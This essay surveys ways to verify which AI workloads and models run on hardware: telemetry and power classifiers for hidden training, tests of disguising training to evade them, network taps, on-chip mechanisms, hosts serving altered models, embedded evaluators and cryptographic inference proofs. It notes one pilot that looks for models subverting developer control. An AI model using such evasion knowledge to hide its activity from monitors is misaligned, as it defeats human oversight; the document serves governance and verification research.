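Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, citing *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). That paper describes the task as distinguishing AI workloads and warns that the result may not hold for frontier models. The data came from a GPU cluster at MIT. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) lists 3,430 labelled jobs from the cluster, all of them common neural networks for images, language or graphs. The 95% therefore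 probably measures how well a classifier distinguishes types of neural network, rather than AI from other work. Recognising the architecture is closer to identifying the model, but many different models can share an architecture.

In April 2026, Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested classification against deliberate disguise. Two months later, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) reported such a test in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They recorded nine standard readings, such as power, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia GPU models. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. Over five rounds, they then tried to disguise training and improved the classifier in response. It caught 43–87% of the hardest disguises when it had not seen them before.

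The classifier also labeled about 3% of permitted work as training. On 10,000 GPUs doing only permitted work, that rate would produce roughly 300 false alarms every 30-second window, unless the verifier raised the threshold or waited for repeated alarms. The method also needs readings that the operator can't falsify, which ordinary GPUs don't guarantee.

Gargiulo and Kulp avoid that problem by clamping their own current probe around a GPU's power cables. From five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other programs on one H200, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. It also worked on models missing from its training data. This helps a regulator looking for hidden training, but it also shows that the classifier relies on patterns common to many models, which are of little use for telling them apart. Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways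 of disguising training, which slowed it by 28–69%. Detection fell to 48–88% for the hardest disguise, but an extra rule raised it to at least 98%.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a method that could come closer to identifying a model. The verifier records the GPU's current during the work its operator has declared, then flags any later activity that doesn't resemble those recordings. Without using any examples of training, the method flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows that contained training. Run continuously, it caught all 188 hidden training episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

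An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared, which could be running a different model. But Kimpson used one small model, with 168 million weights, on one H200, and did not test whether the method detects when one model replaces another. When the recordings left out prompt reading, the method flagged all of it as undeclared, so it does detect large differences within a single model's work.

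The recordings have to be complete and uncorrupted, or the check can miss training. They also have to cover several days. With only a four-minute recording from one day, the method flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. That test used a digital chip with fixed weights. An analog chip's conductances drift, so it would probably need new recordings regularly.

Metering the power supply of a whole data centre depends less on the type of chip. When many chips train one model together, they alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results, which makes the building's power draw rise and fall. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector for this rhythm. In simulations, it found at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. They have not tested it on a real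 data centre, and other work with a similar rhythm would also set it off. They modelled inference as having no such rhythm, so the method can't help identify which AI model is answering users.

These classifiers were trained on GPU jobs, and they don't always work as well on a different GPU model. Rahman and Tajdari found that a classifier trained on eight GPU models was at least 99% accurate on the ninth, but when they trained it on a single consumer GPU, its accuracy on data-centre GPUs often fell below 50%. A verifier who wanted to classify work on TPUs or PIM chips would therefore be wise to record examples on those chips first. Gargiulo and Kulp also leave other hardware architectures as an open question.

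The distinction between training and inference hardly matters for HC1, because nobody can train its base weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists inference-only chips among the technologies governments should start developing early, since a country could use them without raising suspicion of secret training. HC1 is nearly such a chip, though Taalas built it for speed.

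### Recording what enters and leaves a server

A verifier could also monitor the cables instead of the chips, using a network tap to copy the data passing between machines. A tap doesn't depend on how a chip multiplies, so it could work with a GPU, an analog chip or HC1, as long as the traffic goes through a cable the verifier can reach. The interlock in a network card can monitor traffic in a similar way and can also block it.

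Recorded traffic can contain the prompt, the answer and any weights that arrive over the network, which may be enough for a verifier who also has the claimed model to rerun a sample of requests. The traffic won't include weights already in the machine when recording began, such as those in HC1's circuits or in an analog array programmed months earlier. If the operator encrypts the traffic, the verifier also needs the keys. Kimpson and colleagues mention taps only briefly and object that they depend on hardware under the operator's control. A power meter outside the building avoids that dependence but provides far less information.

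Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting traffic as well as recording it. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. Language model inference needs little outside bandwidth because only text goes in and out. At four bytes per token, 17,000 tokens per second is 68 kilobytes per second. Chips training a model together normally have to exchange an adjustment for every weight, which for 8 billion weights at two bytes each is 16 gigabytes per exchange.

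The limit applies to the link, so the type of chip behind it matters little. But new training methods are making the limit less effective. Ansari notes that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights over ordinary internet connections, and that one project exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. A slow link also doesn't show which model is running, since any model that fits on the 128 chips could send answers through it.

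### Building the features now or waiting

The main argument for starting soon is that on-chip mechanisms take years to develop and spread, so a government that waited for a crisis would face it with chips that lacked them. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, plus four years for wide adoption. Petrie and Aarne estimate one to four years to change the leading chip designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones in frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years.

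O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, argue that researchers should prepare tools that governments can later choose whether to use. They add that trustworthy monitoring might reduce the need to extend export controls to more countries. Ansari sees limited time to act, because governments can conveniently require new features while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, but this concentration may not last.

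Security is the most serious technical objection. Petrie and Aarne think state attackers could probably defeat the best enclosures available. Ansari replies that protection is good enough if breaking it costs companies more than obeying the rule, and if a state that breaks it leaves traces inspectors can find. This standard is reasonable for an agreement with regular inspections. It is much weaker where inspectors can't visit, which is where governments would most like to rely on the hardware alone.

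The licence blocks appear to take up little chip area, but enclosures would change how companies run data centres. A modern AI chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat that must escape the sealed box, and technicians can't open the box to replace a failed part. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips, but note that this is harder with Google's TPUs because those are connected in a grid, and one failed chip disrupts the routes between the others. Their target for the added cost is 1–2% in typical cases and about 5% where regulation requires the features.

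Many governments would also object to depending on chips that another country could switch off. The US and a few allies dominate the supply of advanced chips, so they would probably control the shutdown mechanism. Petrie and colleagues propose requiring several states to approve important decisions, but Ansari points out that nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail. Identifying a model only requires chips to report information, which governments would find easier to accept than a feature that disables chips.

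The case for building now is also stronger for some designs than for others, because a feature that takes four to eight years to spread must work with the chips companies are using by then. Counters designed around a GPU's instructions may not suit those chips. An updatable guarantee processor that monitors the data going in and out is more likely to suit them, and it is the design most able to provide evidence about the model. However, it is harder to build than counters, and Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to involve security compromises.

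## Auditing frontier systems served on mixed hardware

Guarantee processors exist only as proposals, so an auditor checking a hosted frontier model today depends largely on what its developer provides. The auditor usually tests the model shortly before release. The developer then copies it onto thousands of chips, often of several kinds, and may keep changing the software, the settings or the model itself. The findings stay useful only if the tested model is the one that answers users, whichever chip handles the request.

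An evaluator who tests a model through an API, an interface for sending requests to a model on the developer's own machines, can't see the files or chips behind it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way. OpenAI served two versions for the test: the final checkpoint, meaning the saved weights at the end of training, and one it called "railfree". After release, an outside evaluator also can't confirm that the model it tested is the one users get, as Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

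### The chips behind Claude, GPT and Gemini

Anthropic's mix of hardware is the best documented. In 2025 it served its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Mullick (2026), in *Anthropic to develop custom AI chips for Claude*, reported in August that Anthropic would continue to use all three suppliers while a new team designed its own processors. Martindale (2026), in *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs*, names Samsung as the reported manufacturer.

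Anthropic has TPU and GPU contracts worth about $800 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). The company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026 and estimates that less than a third of that went to serving customers. An auditor therefore couldn't determine from an inventory of its hardware which chips serve customers.

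The hardware mix can also change quickly. Anthropic said in November that its Claude Mythos Preview model took about three days to get prompt processing for one model running on AMD's MI355X GPUs (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*). Such work used to take up to 12 months. Prompt processing is only the first part of inference, so this doesn't show that AMD chips serve Claude. But if moving a model to a new type of chip takes days, a provider can add one between audits.

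OpenAI uses wafer-sized accelerators from Cerebras as well as GPUs. Cerebras now handles inference for OpenAI, and OpenAI has committed to 6 gigawatts of AMD hardware, according to Peake's *AI Chip Architectures*. Mowshowitz's *GPT-5.6* reports that OpenAI planned to offer GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips at 750 tokens per second, with limited capacity at first. A test through the ordinary API might not reach those chips. Google trains Gemini on TPUs and also runs it on them in its Private AI Compute service.

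No published evidence shows an analog or hardwired chip serving a frontier model. Peake says analog and neuromorphic designs are in serious development, but lists only GPUs, TPUs, Trainium, Cerebras and Groq as having reached real deployment. Taalas's HC1 holds only a small Llama model.

### Faults that made one model behave differently

A model can behave differently on different machines even if nobody has tried to swap it. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving systems made Claude's answers worse. McAllister (2025), in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, explained them on the company's behalf, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) gives the affected models and dates:

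- **Routing.** From August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a different context window. The share rose from 0.8% to 16% in the worst hour, on August 31.
- **Corrupted output.** A wrong setting on TPU servers caused errors as the software chose tokens. It affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 from August 25 to 28, and Sonnet 4 from August 25 to September 2.
- **Compilation.** A compiler translates a program into instructions for a particular chip. A hidden error in the TPU compiler disrupted a step that quickly picks out the most likely tokens. Haiku 3.5 gave affected answers for almost two weeks.

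The second and third faults were specific to TPUs, so they are the clearest evidence that error alone can make a model worse on one kind of chip. The 16% applies only to the routing fault, which concerned how Anthropic configured its servers.

User complaints led to the discovery. Anthropic at first found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and began to investigate in late August, when they became more frequent and persistent. The reports were confusing because the faults overlapped and caused different symptoms on different platforms. Karvonen and colleagues mention symptoms such as Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English prompts and obvious syntax errors in code. Anthropic's public record of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company had measures in place against every cause by September 12, more than five weeks after the first fault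 began.

Anthropic attributes the faults to routing, settings and a compiler, not the weights, so a hash of the weights would presumably have matched throughout. Attestation of the software might not have helped either, because Anthropic had approved the faulty software and a report would have confirmed that it was running. A check on the answers had a better chance of finding the faults, since Token-DiFR can detect errors in how a host chooses tokens, but Activation-DiFR could have missed both TPU faults. Either test would have needed Claude's weights, which Anthropic doesn't publish.

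### Hosts that serve altered open models

Open models allow a more direct comparison, because many companies serve the same published weights. In 2025 Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K2, compared other companies' copies of the model with a reference version on tool calling, in which a model calls another program, for example to run a search. Karvonen and colleagues report that some vendors reached only 61–72% similarity to the reference, and they describe the statistics as coarse. A low score also doesn't identify the cause, which could be heavier quantization, a wrong prompt format or a fault like Anthropic's.

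Gao and colleagues (2025) designed a test that needs nothing but text. The auditor collects answers from a trusted copy of the model and from the hosted service, then measures how alike they are. In the version that Karvonen and colleagues describe, the similarity k(x, y) of two answers depends on how many positions hold the same character or token. The test compares the similarity within each group with the similarity between the groups:

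$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

Here x and x′ are answers from the trusted copy, y and y′ are answers from the service, and 𝔼 means the average. Suppose two answers from the same source agree at 40% of positions, but answers from different sources agree at 30%. The result is 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.2. A value clearly above zero suggests the service runs something other than the trusted copy.

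Zhu and colleagues' rank-based test uses more information. For each prompt, they take one answer from the service and typically 100 from their own copy of the model, then rank the service's answer among them by the probability their copy assigns it. If both are the same model, every rank is equally likely. If the service's answers cluster at one end, something has changed. The test needs the model's probabilities, so an outsider can't use it on a closed model, whereas Gao and colleagues' test needs only trusted samples.

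Outright substitution looks uncommon among hosts of open models, since Parikh's audit found only one apparent case. These studies provide less evidence about Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which serve their own closed models, because those models have no published weights for comparison.

### What assessors can see inside the companies

Until recently, outside assessors mostly worked remotely. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside teams that signed nondisclosure agreements, tested early checkpoints and submitted their publications to OpenAI for approval. OpenAI's sample contract treats the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. A tester might therefore need permission to publish a comparison of those outputs with the later public service.

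In September 2026, frontier companies committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Anthropic announced in October that it had started with METR (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026), and it also works with SecureBio and Accenture. Six METR employees now have workspace at Anthropic, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

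This access can produce findings that no outside test could, but readers can't always check them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions. Redactions mattered much less in METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which studied four companies' internal AI agents.

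In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the access is narrower than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Assessors may still see model checkpoints, source code and monitoring systems if their work requires it. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the first assessments focus on models "during training and internal use".

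Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models subvert their developers' control. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI provides a "formal attestation" or Apollo can establish the finding independently. "Attestation" here means a company's confirmation of a statement, not a signed report from hardware.

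Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can also read selected alignment evaluations and many transcripts of earlier runs. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models and receives no payment. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the unredacted findings.

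None of these arrangements, as the participants describe them, includes technical proof that the model an assessor examined is the one answering the public. Most of the work concerns stages before public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. That is a good reason to examine internal use first, but assessors must still rely on the developer's own records to establish which model serves the public.

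### Duties after an evaluation

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, asks developers to update their safety report on a model if its capabilities change materially, for example through further training. Moving the same model to another kind of chip wouldn't obviously count. The code's documentation form also has a field for evidence of a model's authenticity. This can be a hash if the developer distributes the files. If the developer only offers a service, it can be a web address, though that doesn't identify the weights behind it.

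In the US, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. As Anthropic describes it, the pledge covers who assesses a company but includes no rule about changes made after an assessment. Ansari found in April 2026 that EU, US and UK policies all relied on companies' own figures for training compute and had no independent technical way to check them. A regulator that can't check the size of a training run is unlikely to be able to check which model produced an individual answer, although that is a different task.

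A technical proof is closer than these rules suggest. In November, Anthropic and its collaborators released FlashProve, a prototype that proves cryptographically that one committed model generated one particular reply. An evaluator and a user could each check answers against the same commitment, without seeing the weights. The published tests use Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. Pogorelec gives these figures:

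| Step | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Commit to the weights, once per model | 39 minutes, for roughly 16 million requests |
| Prove answers on one H100 | About 110 tokens per second |
| Store the proof of a 1,024-token request | 18.78 megabytes |
| Check that proof on 24 processor threads | About 17 seconds |

This is much faster than Lim and Yong's sampled proof of Llama-2-70B, which needed hours for each recorded inference. Proving every answer is still impractical, because proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as serving the same model normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested. The team also warns that its paper, its formally verified protocol and the running code may not match exactly, so someone has to compare them by hand.

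### Whether access and records are enough

Within one country, a regulator with legal powers to demand logs, question engineers and punish false statements can reasonably rely on access and records. Records can also reveal faults that proving which weights ran would miss, such as Anthropic's routing error. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, and calls them the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down development.

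*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and close social ties to the industry, and that any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. The last point is the strongest, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. For example, a British House of Commons committee recently asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 to supply the missing material, but accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

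So domestic auditing depends on legal powers that voluntary programmes lack. With those powers, hardware evidence would be useful but probably not essential, since a company that lied about its deployed model would have to falsify records and rely on its employees to stay silent.

That reasoning mostly fails between rival states. Neither side is likely to give the other's inspectors employee-like access to its leading laboratories, and neither can punish the other's engineers for lying. Ansari finds that the mechanisms most needed to verify treaties are the least mature. Attestation has another weakness here, because a government that distrusts the US has little reason to accept a signature whose value depends on an American chipmaker.

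A cryptographic proof doesn't require that trust, since the verifier checks the mathematics. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. However, a proof covers only the answer it accompanies, so it can't show that a country isn't running an undeclared model on other chips, which is probably what a rival would worry about most.

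### One service on four kinds of chip

Suppose an auditor tests model M on GPUs in September. By December, the provider sends 60% of requests to attested GPUs, 30% to TPUs rented from Google, 8% to analog cards and 2% to hardwired chips. No company is known to run such a mix. The auditor wants to know whether every user still gets the model that was tested.

The GPUs provide the most evidence. If their attested software contains a hash of the weights, the auditor can compare it with the hash from September. The auditor still can't link a particular answer to these machines unless the software signs that answer.

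For the TPUs, the auditor has to rely on Google's internal checks, which aren't known to cover the weights. Google is at least a separate company from the provider in this example.

On the analog cards, the provider can show which file it sent to the arrays, but not exactly which weights the arrays now hold. The weights on the hardwired chips cannot be changed, so if the provider corrected a flaw in M in October, any of these chips it had not replaced would still be using the September weights in December. The auditor's report would then be accurate for those chips but less accurate for the GPUs.

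Testing the service from outside may not reach every chip. If each request goes to a random machine, the probability that n requests reach hardware with a share q of the traffic at least once is

$$P = 1 - (1-q)^n$$

With 50 requests, the chance of reaching at least one analog card is 98%, but the chance of reaching a hardwired chip is only 64%. Real services may not route requests at random. Anthropic's routing in 2025 was "sticky", so a user whose request had reached a wrong server was likely to return to it. An auditor with one account could therefore see only good answers while another user saw mostly bad ones.

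The table lists the published evidence for each kind of chip. "None" means that nothing has been published.

| Evidence | Attested GPUs | TPUs | Analog cards | Hardwired chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed report on hardware or software | From the GPU and the server's processor | From the surrounding machine, for Google's own checks | None | None |
| Signed evidence of the weights | Research designs that hash the files | None | None | None |
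| Exact rerun | On matching GPUs and software | None | None | None |
| Rerun that allows small differences | On several GPU types | None | None | None |
| Cryptographic proof of an answer | Prototypes, including FlashProve | None | None | None |
| Power or usage readings that separate training from inference | On several GPU types | None | None | None |

The TPU column matters a great deal for frontier models, because Claude and Gemini both run on TPUs and two of Anthropic's three faults in 2025 occurred on them. No frontier model is known to run on analog or hardwired chips, so those columns matter little at present.
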